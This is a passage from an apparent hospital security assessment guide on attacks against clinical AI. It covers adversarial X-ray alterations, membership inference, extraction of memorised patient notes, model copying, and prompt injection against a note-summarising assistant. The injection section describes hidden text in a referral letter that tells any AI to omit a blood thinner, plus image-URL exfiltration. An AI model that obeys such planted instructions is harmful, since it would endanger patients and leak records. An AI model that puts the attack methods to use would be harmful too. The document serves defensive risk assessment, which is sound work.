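| Finlayson and colleagues, collapsed lung | Substitute | None | 0.02 per pixel | Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1% |
| The same, retina | Substitute | None | 0.02 per pixel | Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0.01% |
| The same, skin | Substitute | None | 0.02 per pixel | Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 37.9% |

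More recent medical work has explored other kinds of alteration and attacks that transfer better between models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, designed a transfer attack that concentrates on the diseased area of the image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image-generating model to make clinically plausible changes to X-rays instead of adding faint noise. The paper leaves transfer and query attacks to later work, so it does not show what an attacker without a copy of the model could do.

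Attackers can also alter measurements. In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020) changed readings from eight medical devices. This lowered a monitoring model's accuracy by 32.27%, but produced the specific wrong result they wanted in only 20.43% of attempts. Their totals combine attacks that need different levels of access, and they classed HopSkipJump as white-box although it needs only the model's decisions, so the effect of queries alone can't be separated out.

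### The argument from billing fraud

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) argues that financial incentives would eventually lead people to use these attacks in medicine. US healthcare providers already choose billing codes with insurers' fraud-detection software in mind, and some routinely bill for more expensive services than they performed.

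Suppose an insurer pays for mole removal only if a model classifies a photograph of the mole as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer then checked that each photograph came from the right patient, the dermatologist would have a reason to alter the patient's own photograph imperceptibly. Blocking a simple fraud makes a more technical one worthwhile. The dermatologist could also choose borderline moles, on which honest experts disagree, so that the result would not look odd to a human reviewer.

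Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found such an attack in healthcare. Their argument also depends on insurers letting a model decide payments. Where insurers do, a fraudster is unusually well placed because they have weeks to work on an image and a legitimate way to submit it. At the example hospital, no payment depends on the triage flag, so this financial motive is missing.

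### What happens to an altered film in a hospital

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) says that attacks of this kind have posed no significant threat to complex systems outside the laboratory, and that researchers have mostly attacked models on their own rather than whole systems. A hospital can check how far this applies to its own systems by tracing the path an altered image would take from the attacker's computer to the radiologist's report.

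File conversion can erase small changes. DICOM files store brightness as whole numbers, often with 4,096 levels for an X-ray. ZOO's test changes of 0.0001 would be less than half a level, so rounding would remove them. A finished alteration of 0.02 would be about 82 levels and would survive. The preprocessing code then shrinks the image. If it reduces 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224, each pixel the model receives is an average of about 100 original ones. This averaging removes fine noise but leaves broad, smooth patterns. Lossy compression would have a similar effect.

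Neither Koga and Takemoto nor Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues sent their altered images through a PACS, so their success rates may be too high for a real hospital. Conversion hampers transfer attacks most, because the attacker has to guess how the hospital's software prepares images, whereas an attacker who queries the live system gets scores that already include the effects of conversion. The tests in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* suggest that simple preprocessing is unlikely to be an adequate defence.

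Limited access is often a bigger obstacle. The table compares an attacker who can submit 100 films a day unnoticed with one who has stolen a service account, the login that one program uses to connect to another. It assumes the server can process ten films a second.

| Queries | What they would pay for | At 100 a day | At ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | An average Square Attack on an ImageNet photograph | 4 days | 40 seconds |
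| 10,000 | The larger limit in *STROKE* | 100 days | 17 minutes |
| 100,352 | One full gradient for a 224 by 224 film | 2.7 years | 2.8 hours |
| 2 million | Koga and Takemoto's reusable pattern, at most | 55 years | 2.3 days |

The example hospital takes 150 chest X-rays a day, so 10,000 queries equal more than two months of normal work. Test films sent through the PACS would also appear on the radiologists' reading list, where even 100 extra a day would be hard to miss. An attacker would do much better with the service account that the PACS uses to send films straight to the triage server.

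The time available also limits an attack. If the server scores each film two minutes after the X-ray, an attacker working on that particular film can make 1,200 queries at ten a second, but almost none at 100 a day. The attacker could instead delay the film, which staff may notice, or use a pattern prepared in advance.

The attacker then has to alter the film that the server will score. This is easy when the patient supplies the image. Chang and colleagues note that telemedicine relies on data from patients, so someone who photographs their own mole at home controls the whole file. At the example hospital, staff take the X-rays, so the attacker needs access to the internal network. Changing the film in the PACS would also alter the radiologist's copy, while changing it on the way to the triage server would affect only the model. An intruder with that much control may have simpler ways to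 cause the same harm.

An attacker who uses a printed or digital patch doesn't have to prepare each image separately. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues made patches that worked on any image, and suggested that someone could fix one to the lens of a retinal camera. A patch prepared on a substitute model cut accuracy on chest X-rays to 9.7%. But the patch was plainly visible, and a radiologist who saw it on a film would question it.

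If the alterations are faint, the radiologist probably won't notice the attack but can still see the disease. There is little evidence on what clinicians notice. In *When Background Matters* (2026), a paper on transfer attacks against models that describe medical images in words, three medical interns rated 30 cases for each type of image. They judged how well the altered image preserved the original's quality and whether the model's new description was clinically harmful. They were comparing pairs in a study, which differs from reading a long list of films on a busy shift.

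False alarms also matter. Koga and Takemoto found it easier to make films look diseased than to make them look normal. An intruder who added such a pattern to every film could fill the top of the reading list with normal films, and the flag would no longer help radiologists find the urgent cases.

### Is the example hospital's triage model exposed?

Six questions settle most of the matter.

| Question | Answer at the example hospital |
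|---|---|
| Who can submit films and see the results? | Anyone on the network who gives the PACS an approved name and has a view-only login, which shows exact scores |
| How many queries could they make unnoticed? | Few through the PACS, but possibly thousands through a stolen service account |
| Could they practise on another model? | Yes, on a stolen model file or perhaps a copy of the commercial product |
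| Could the same person alter a patient's film before the server scores it? | Yes, between the PACS and the triage server |
| How long would they have? | About two minutes, unless they held the film back |
| What happens after a wrong score? | A radiologist reads the film the same day |

An intruder inside the network could attack the model, but a patient or an outsider without network access could not. The intruder would probably use an alteration prepared in advance, because two minutes is little time to search for one.

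These answers don't show how many queries an attack on this model would need, but with the supplier's permission the hospital can measure that on its isolated test server, using public X-rays saved as DICOM files and sent through the normal preprocessing. The testers should run one attack that uses the model's scores, one that uses only its decisions and one prepared on a substitute model, and record how many X-rays change from flagged to unflagged as the number of queries grows.

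This work may soon not need a specialist. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) tests AI agents on models that use tables of patient data, and considers how small hospitals could benefit if an agent could complete a formal audit in under 30 minutes. Attackers could use such agents too. If many films on the test server lose their flag within 1,200 queries, an intruder with the service account could attack a new film before the server scores it, and the hospital should reconsider its decision to accept that risk.

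## Assessing queries meant to reveal patient data or copy the model

An attacker who can submit films to the example hospital's triage server and read the scores may try to extract information rather than cause a wrong result. The scores depend on the model's parameters, which depend on the training records, so each score reveals a little about both. Query attacks exploit this in four main ways.

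| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's scores, and all or part of a person's record | Whether that record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | Scores, or preferably the model's internals | What a typical training example with a given label looks like |
| Extraction of memorised text | Text from a language model, and often some details about a patient | Passages from the training notes |
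| Model extraction | Scores or decisions for many inputs | A copy of the model, or a model that behaves like it |

Researchers commonly assume that the attacker also knows the model's design and has similar data to practise on, according to Chang and colleagues.

### How membership inference works

A model tends to give slightly more confident results for its training records than for new ones. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient's chest X-ray was in a model's training data, and the model scores it 0.97 for pneumonia. An obvious case of pneumonia might score 0.97 anyway, so the attacker needs to know how a model that wasn't trained on the X-ray would score it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* describes the classic method, in which the attacker trains several imitation models, known as shadow models. The attacker knows which records went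 into each one, so they can learn how scores for training records differ from scores for other records.

Researchers judge an attack by its true-positive rate, the share of training records it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of other records it flags. For example, an attacker might test 10,000 people using an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | 1% were in the training data | Half were in the training data |
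|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct positive results | 5 | 250 |
| False positive results | 99 | 50 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 5 in 104, or 4.8% | 250 in 300, or 83% |

If p is the share of candidates who were in the training data, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the chance that a positive result is right is:

p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

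A positive result here multiplies the odds that a person is in the training data by five, from 1:99 to 5:99 or from 1:1 to 5:1. The attack works equally well in both cases, but an attacker who already had strong grounds for suspicion ends up much more certain. The attack misses 95% of the people in the training data, so a negative result is very weak evidence that someone is not in it.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that these attacks are a weak threat in realistic conditions. Jebreel and colleagues assume that 10% of candidates were in the training data, and require an attack's positive results to be right 95% of the time, so that a person it identifies could not plausibly deny having been in that data. An attack with a 5% true-positive rate would then need a false-positive rate below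 0.03%. The attack must also be within an attacker's resources and work on an accurate model that isn't overfitted, meaning it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. None of the prominent attacks they reviewed met all these conditions.

The arithmetic is correct, but 95% is a high threshold for judging harm. A blackmailer or an abusive partner may act on much weaker evidence, and a false positive can hurt someone too.

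### When membership reveals a diagnosis

If a developer trained a model on ordinary chest X-rays from several hospitals, confirming that someone's X-ray was in the training data shows only that they once had an X-ray at one of those hospitals. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying example, a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Its training data came from people with cancer, so confirming that someone's record was included reveals that they have had the disease, even if the model never outputs a diagnosis.

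Knowing that someone was in the training data would reveal less about them if the data also included many healthy people for comparison. A hospital assessing a model should therefore ask what all the patients in its training data had in common.

### Why average accuracy hides the patients most at risk

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to individual patients in seven datasets, which included chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random selections of about half the patients. They could then compare how confident models were about a record when they had trained on it and when they had not. The success of the attack on one record is:

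AUC = Φ[(m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)]

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence, measured in log-odds, for models trained on the record, and m₀ and s₀ are the same for models not trained on it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If m₁ is 4, m₀ is 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is 0.98.

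Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, who can easily be missed in an average. For example, if the AUC is 0.5 for 9,990 patients and 0.99 for the other ten, the average is 0.5005.

A normal film resembles thousands of others, so removing it from the training data barely changes the model. A film of a rare disease may be the only one of its kind, and the model may have to fit that particular film to classify it correctly. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that memorisation in medical generative models also depends on how rare and distinctive a sample is. In the mammogram dataset, images with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the dataset overall, although the models predicted only breast density. In the emergency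 department data, records of patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed records.

Larger models exposed more patients. In the skin dataset, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 for about one patient in ten with the largest model and for none with the smallest. That dataset had no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a different patient. The larger models also diagnosed skin conditions better, so choosing a smaller one to protect patients would mean worse diagnoses.

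The main results assume that the attacker has the patient's full record. Attacks with partial records generally did worse, but some emergency patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only basic details such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. This evidence qualifies the argument of Jebreel and colleagues, who reviewed attacks mostly on non-medical data. Membership inference may pose little risk to most patients but a high risk to a few, often those with unusual conditions.

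### Tests on health-record models

Average results for models trained on health records have also been close to chance. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, an open language model that answers questions about a patient's record. They used the probability the model gave each answer to try to separate 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in its training data from 10,000 it had not seen. The AUC was 0.54. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 1.46% of the training pairs. If half the candidates were in the training data, a positive result would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

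Paraphrasing the questions and answers barely changed the result, so the attacker doesn't need the exact wording to get this weak signal. But they need the probabilities the model assigns to words, which a chat window normally doesn't show. The figures are averages over all the pairs, so they could hide a few exposed patients.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on coded diagnoses, tests and prescriptions instead of written notes in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They found no statistically significant sign of membership in the training data in 10,000 samples. They also gave the model part of a patient's record and counted a sensitive diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the model's attempts to continue the record. The model never reached that threshold from demographic details alone. From the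 first 50 codes, it predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients, and about 72% of those predictions were correct.

A model can predict a patient's diagnosis correctly through ordinary medical inference, without having memorised the patient. One record contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts. To test for memorisation, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prediction again. If a small change in age makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorised that patient, though some conditions vary with age.

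### Reconstructing training data by model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that gets the highest possible score for a chosen label. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fredrikson and colleagues. As in an evasion attack, gradients make the search easier, and an attacker who sees only outputs has to estimate the gradients or use other tools. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) reports that, with image-generating networks, black-box reconstructions can sometimes be better than white-box ones.

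*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that black-box inversion of a face-recognition model covering 40 people took about 20,600 queries for one recognisable face. Reconstructing all 40 faces would have taken around 800,000. The researchers reduced this total by using 41,216 queries to copy the model and then inverting the copy on their own computer.

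The face attack succeeded because each label belonged to one person. The label "abnormal" in a triage model covers thousands of patients, so the same search would probably produce a blurred composite matching no one's film. Individual records are generally harder to recover, and Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* that many training samples resisted even the most advanced attack. Inversion is therefore a low priority for the example hospital's triage model, but it would matter more for a model with one label per patient.

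### Extracting text that a language model has memorised

A language model trained on patients' notes can sometimes reproduce passages from them. An attacker prompts the model to generate text, then looks for passages to which it assigns a much higher probability than a second language model does. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* explains that this difference suggests memorisation, and that rare or unique passages are the most exposed.

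The most detailed medical test is in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 US family practices. The notes still contained names and other identifying details. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and asked it to write a clinical note.

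Someone who knew only a patient's age, sex, marital status, job and number of children could extract very little. On average, 4.8% of the generated note matched the patient's real notes in runs of at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers then supplied what an appointment reminder might contain (the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage, and those notes drew on an average of 2.8 different notes about the patient.

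The table shows how well the generated notes distinguished patients with a diagnosis from patients without it. As before, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Diagnosis | Public details only | Appointment details |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| HIV | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Anxiety | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Depression | 0.45 | 0.58 |

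To check that these results came from memorisation, the researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. With appointment details, the figures for abortion and HIV were about 0.3 lower for those patients. A relative who finds a reminder letter could therefore use such a model to learn something they could not have guessed.

The experiment may overstate the risk in practice for several reasons. The scores cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. For abortion and HIV, about a third of the notes did so across all the tests. Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six diagnoses. The model had not gone through the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. That training might suppress copying, but it might also make the model more willing to answer intrusive questions. About 36% of the copied tokens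 were standard template text, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found similar copying after training an open model to suggest diagnoses using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 30 identifying details their software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, including histories of substance use. Automatically removing names before training would therefore have left some sensitive details in the records.

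When the researchers supplied 50 tokens of a record, about 2% of outputs contained a copied run of 30 tokens, compared with 28% when they supplied 500. But an attacker with 500 tokens of a record already knows a lot about the patient. Some of the overlap was also probably stock medical phrasing, because the original model, before training on the records, matched them in 7% of outputs with the longer prompt. Memorisation rose sharply while the model was still getting better at diagnosis, so stopping training before the model overfits would not prevent it.

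An attacker also has to decide whether a plausible passage is real. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, point out that language models can produce text almost identical to a real document that was never in their training data. Researchers can check the output against the training notes, but an outsider usually can't. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a leak without an attacker, in which a doctor writing a discharge note accepts a suggested sentence containing another patient's name and a phone number.

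### Copying a small model exactly

Suppose a hospital website offers a logistic risk score that uses 20 features, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient has diabetes. The score multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. The log-odds of that probability equal the total before conversion:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

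The attacker must find 21 unknowns: the 20 weights and the constant. Each exact probability gives one linear equation, so 21 queries are enough if no query's equation can be worked out from the others.

1. The attacker enters zero for every feature. If the website returns 5%, the log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944, which is b.
2. They change diabetes from 0 to 1 and leave everything else at zero. If the website now returns 12%, the log-odds are −1.992. The weight for diabetes is the difference, 0.952.
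3. They do the same for the other 19 features.

If the website rejects a blood pressure of zero, the attacker can start from a realistic patient and change one feature at a time. The number of patients in the training data doesn't affect how many queries the attacker needs.

Rounding makes each equation less precise, so copying the model is slower and less exact, but still possible. If the website shows whole percentages, "5%" could mean 4.5% to 5.5%, and "12%" could mean 11.5% to 12.5%. The weight for diabetes could then be anywhere from about 0.80 to 1.11. The attacker can narrow this range with more queries, using patients whose risk is near 50%, where a rounding error changes the log-odds less. They can also adjust a continuous feature such as age until the display switches from 12% to 13%, which shows that the true value is almost exactly 12.5%.

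Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack on Amazon's machine-learning service, targeting models they had trained themselves. Copying a model that predicted income took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. When a service returned only decisions, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Copying a risk score can do little harm. Many clinical scores are already published, and a set of 21 numbers contains no patient's record. A company that charges for each use of a secret score would have more to lose.

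### Why large models are harder to copy

A neural network has far more unknowns, and its equations aren't linear, so the attacker's solver may find only a poor approximation. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, to copy a small network with 2,225 parameters. The copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test data. At the same rate, a network with 1.5 million parameters would take 7.5 million queries, or nearly nine days at ten a second. That estimate isn't reliable for a modern imaging model, but it shows why an attacker can't simply reuse the method for a 20-feature score.

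An attacker can instead settle for a substitute model trained on the target's answers, as in some transfer attacks. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish the substitute's accuracy (how often it is right) from its fidelity (how often it agrees with the target). A rival that wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone preparing an evasion attack needs the substitute to match the target even on films the target gets wrong.

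Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Some attackers had images like the target's training data, while others used unrelated images or generated their own. The experiments differ so much that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared fairly, so a hospital can't apply a typical query count from these papers to an X-ray product. The hospital can still check whether there is an easier way to copy the model without queries, such as taking the model file from the example hospital's forgotten test server.

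### Attacks on services and on released model files

A company that runs a model as a service can hide scores, limit queries, keep logs and close accounts. If it releases the model file instead, anyone who downloads it can run unlimited queries in private and examine the internals, and the company can't recall the copies.

Most of the recent medical evidence comes from models that researchers ran themselves. Nemecek and colleagues used an open model, while Ronaghi and colleagues and Li, Qian and colleagues trained their own versions. They queried the models without using the internals, but a real service might not have allowed the same queries. Tramèr and colleagues attacked live commercial services, but the models they attacked were their own and were unrelated to hospital care.

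Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models that are free to download. They used a third downloadable model for comparison, so they didn't need to train one themselves, and an ordinary computer would have been enough. On 50,000 films, the attack reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The films in each model's training data came from one hospital and the rest from another, so the attack may partly have detected differences between the hospitals. A real attacker could use those differences too, but they would help less in distinguishing between patients from the same hospital.

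Li, Qian and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical language model trained on hospital notes from a research database. When given 50 tokens of a note, it reproduced a run of 30 tokens in about 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a general model from the family it was built on. Identifying details had already been removed from the notes, which limits the harm. But if a developer released a model trained on identifiable notes, correcting the original notes would not undo the leak.

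### Query attacks compared with stealing the database

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 2,000 patients at its HIV clinic. An intruder who copies the clinic's database gets all 2,000 names, with diagnoses, test results and addresses. Another attacker runs membership inference on 4,000 people, half of them clinic patients. At the rates used earlier, the attack correctly flags 5% of the patients, or 100 people, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or 20 people. The attacker can't tell which of the 120 are patients, and the attack misses the other 1,900 patients. The attacker also needs some medical data on all 4,000 people before starting, and the most likely source is a stolen database.

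Extracting memorised text can reveal more about each person, but the attacker still has to work patient by patient and sort real passages from invented ones. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues accept that large data breaches are often a simpler way to get sensitive information than attacks on models. For a criminal who wants records to sell, the database is a much better target.

The comparison changes when the hospital guards the records well but makes the model public. If the HIV clinic's research team publishes its model, a stranger who cannot get into the database can download the file and test it for months. The attacker may care about only one person, such as a former partner or a job applicant, and may already have that person's appointment details or an old test result. An attack that reveals little about most of the thousands of patients can still expose that person. Before publishing,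 the team should measure the risk to each patient and consider differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model.

The example hospital never retrains its triage model and has sent the supplier no films for training, so its patients are not in the training data. Membership inference on the triage server could expose only patients of the hospitals that supplied the films. A network intruder who wants the example hospital's records would go to the PACS or the EHR.

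The threat from the note assistant depends on whether its vendor trains the language model on customers' notes. If the vendor uses the notes only to write summaries, the model cannot memorise them. If the vendor also trains the model on them, staff at every other customer can query a model that may contain the example hospital's notes, even though they cannot open its EHR. The hospital has to get the vendor's answer in writing before it can rate this threat.

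## Assessing language-model assistants and agents

An attacker can mislead the example hospital's note assistant without logging in to it, by getting text into a patient's record that the assistant will read when a doctor asks for a summary. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instructions in a document instead of typing them into the assistant, as in a direct injection. The hospital can trace a direct attack to a login, but an indirect one runs under the login of the doctor who asked for the summary. Morton's *Report highlights LLM cybersecurity threats* describes a related attack called jailbreaking, which gets a model to bypass its safety rules.

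### Why language models mix up data and instructions

Most clinical software keeps instructions and data apart. The triage model's instructions are in its code, and a film is a grid of numbers. Databases can do the same with text if a programmer writes the database command in advance and passes the user's text separately. The database then never treats that text as a command, which prevents SQL injections like those in OpenEMR.

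A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The note assistant's vendor puts its own instructions first, such as a request for a one-page summary, and the patient's notes follow. The model then generates a likely continuation, one token at a time. Markers show where the notes begin, and developers train models to give the vendor's instructions priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it, so a sentence in the notes that reads like an instruction can change the output. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, a report on a session at a 2026 radiology congress, contrasts language models with older AI systems, which have structured inputs and clearer limits.

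Better training can make the model ignore planted instructions more often, but it can't give the hospital the kind of guarantee that a properly written database command does.

### From a referral letter to a wrong summary

An attack on the example hospital's assistant would go through five stages.

1. **Outside document.** Someone using a referring clinic's account sends a letter about a real patient. Below the ordinary text is a line in white letters, addressed to any AI system, asking it to leave out one of the patient's medicines.
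2. **Retrieval.** The letter goes into the EHR. When a doctor opens the record, the preprocessing code gathers the patient's notes, including the letter, and sends them to the vendor.
3. **Model.** The model receives the vendor's instructions and the attacker's line in the same sequence. It may ignore the line or follow it.
4. **Tool.** An agent could now search other records, write an order or send a message. The note assistant has no tools, so it can only return text.
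5. **Effect.** The doctor reads a summary that omits a blood thinner, and may book a procedure without telling the patient to stop taking it.

The letter's author could instead lie, for example by stating that the patient takes no blood thinners. For many purposes this would be the better attack, because it needs no knowledge of AI and could mislead a human reader too. But a careful doctor or a good model may detect that the lie contradicts the correct medicine list elsewhere in the record. A planted instruction can affect how the model treats all the other notes, and the doctor may never see it.

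The damage can also outlast the first summary. If the doctor saves the summary in the EHR, the assistant will read it next time as one of the hospital's own notes, even if someone has deleted the letter.

### Letters, web pages, images and DICOM headers

| Carrier | Who can write it | What a person normally sees | Does a language model at the example hospital read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letter or portal message | Outside clinics and patients | The visible text | Yes, the note assistant |
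| Web page | Anyone | The page as the browser displays it | No, unless the assistant gains web search |
| Text inside an image | Whoever makes or edits the image | The text, unless it is tiny or faint | No, unless the assistant starts reading images |
| DICOM header | Imaging equipment, or anyone who can edit the file | A few of its many fields | No |

People already hide text in documents when they have something to gain. At least seventeen research papers have contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers, according to a radiologist quoted by AuntMinnieEurope. One abstract asked for positive reviews only, in white text on a white background. These cases show that ordinary professionals with no hacking skills will try this, but not how often it works.

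How a document arrives affects whether hidden text survives. A PDF can contain a text layer, which software reads directly regardless of the text's colour. If a clinic faxes the document instead, the hospital receives only a picture of the page, and white text is lost. Faint grey text might survive the fax, and a busy reader might still miss it. The hospital should therefore test each route separately.

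AuntMinnieEurope also describes DICOM headers as a vulnerability, because someone could put instructions in them that a model would read as legitimate input. The article reports no case of this happening. The example hospital's triage model calculates a score from an image and can't follow written instructions, so such text would have no effect on it. Such instructions could affect a tool that used a language model to draft radiology reports, if the hospital bought one and it passed the model the header's free-text fields, such as the study description. That tool might also read words that someone had added to the image itself.

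### How harm depends on what the system can read and do

The same planted sentence can cause a bad summary in one product and a data breach in another.

| System | What it can reach | Worst likely result of an injection | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser with no tools | One patient's notes | A false or incomplete summary | A doctor who checks the notes |
| Assistant with record search | Every record the doctor can open | Another patient's details in the summary | A doctor who spots the wrong details |
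| Agent that writes orders or sends messages | Those records, plus the ordering and messaging systems | A harmful order, or records sent to an outsider | Approval by a person before each action |

To steal information by injection, an attacker needs the system to read their text, have access to something private and have a way of sending it out. The summariser normally can't send anything out, since only the doctor sees its output. But some display panels load pictures from web addresses in the model's output. The doctor's browser then contacts those addresses, which can contain pieces of the notes. The example hospital should check for this before stating that the summariser can't send data out.

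Record search greatly increases what an attacker could reach. The attacker still doesn't see the summary directly, but might see it later. For example, a doctor could paste the summary into a clinic letter without noticing that it includes a line about someone else, and a patient who is the attacker could then read the letter in the portal.

An attacker needs no such accident if the agent can send messages. Bettelheim reports that experts worry an outsider could inject prompts into a physician's agent, have it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. An agent with broad access could also delete information, change passwords and alter orders. If a doctor has to sign every order, the injection produces only a draft, but a doctor who signs dozens of orders a day may not read the extra one closely.

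Brendan Kelly, a doctor at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, proposes that when an agent reads a document, its permissions should drop to those of the document's author. Followed strictly, this rule would leave a clinical agent able to do very little, because most hospital records contain something written outside the hospital. The rule is more useful for assessing the danger, by comparing the author's permissions with the agent's. Suppose patients at the example hospital can read their own records, request appointments and message their doctors. An agent using a doctor's login might also be able to open other patients' records and order drugs. These extra permissions are what a patient could gain from a successful injection.

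Hospitals are beginning to use agents with such powers. Bettelheim reports that in the Imprivata survey, 28% of respondents said their organisations had agents in production, and another 44% said theirs were piloting or testing them. About 88% expected agents to work with at least some autonomy.

### Measuring how often an injection works

If the vendor agrees, the example hospital can measure its own risk with invented patients in the test copy of the EHR. Suppose the testers write 300 records, each with a blood thinner in an old note, and make two versions of each. Both versions include the same referral letter, but in one the letter contains a planted instruction to omit the drug. If the assistant leaves the drug out of 24 summaries with the instruction (8%) and 6 without it (2%), the instruction accounts for about six percentage points. Without the second version, the testers would have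 attributed all eight points to the attack.

A result of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If no instruction works in n trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 trials that is 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a 1% success rate per message, someone who sends 100 portal messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker's wording works no better than the testers'. Attackers can keep rewording their messages, so testers should try many different approaches instead of repeating one sentence 300 times.

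For an agent, testers need to count both how often the model follows a planted instruction and how often the attack succeeds. Suppose the model tries to send a forbidden message in 15 of 300 trials, and a permission check blocks all 15. The attack never succeeds, but the model follows the planted instruction 5% of the time, and the hospital is relying entirely on the permission check to stop it. If the testers record only completed attacks, nobody will know this when an administrator later loosens the check.

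Success rates also go out of date quickly. A rate measured on a model from 2024 may be too high for one released in late 2026, if developers have trained newer models to resist planted instructions. It may also be too low, because a more capable model can carry out a longer series of planted steps and the assistant may have gained tools. The hospital should record the model version, the vendor's instructions and the available tools with each result, and repeat the test when any of them changes, although it depends on the vendor to report a change of model.

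### Four causes that need different responses

When an assistant or agent does something harmful, the cause is often something other than an attack on the model. People may wrongly assume an attack and make a repair that doesn't help.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | Hidden text in papers sent to AI reviewers | Find the text and everything that read it |
| Ordinary software flaw | Dialogflow CX | The supplier fixes the code |
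| Excessive permission | The Ontario meeting recorder | The hospital removes the access |
| Unprompted model error | A summary with an invented diagnosis | Check outputs, and change the model or its task |

The Dialogflow flaw was poor separation between chatbots that shared a Google Cloud project, and it did not depend on misleading a language model. According to Axios, an attacker who had compromised one chatbot could in some cases interfere with others in the same project. Google issued a patch in June 2026, seven months after Varonis found the flaw, and neither company knew of any attack that had used it. A hospital that ran a booking chatbot and a symptom checker in one project could have lost control of both, even if the models resisted planted instructions.

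The Ontario meeting recorder, which Bettelheim identifies as Otter, worked as its maker intended, so there was no flaw to patch. It could enter the meeting because the former physician was still on the calendar invitation. A more accurate model would only have summarized the patients' information more accurately. The hospital needed to remove the old invitation and control which tools could enter its meetings.

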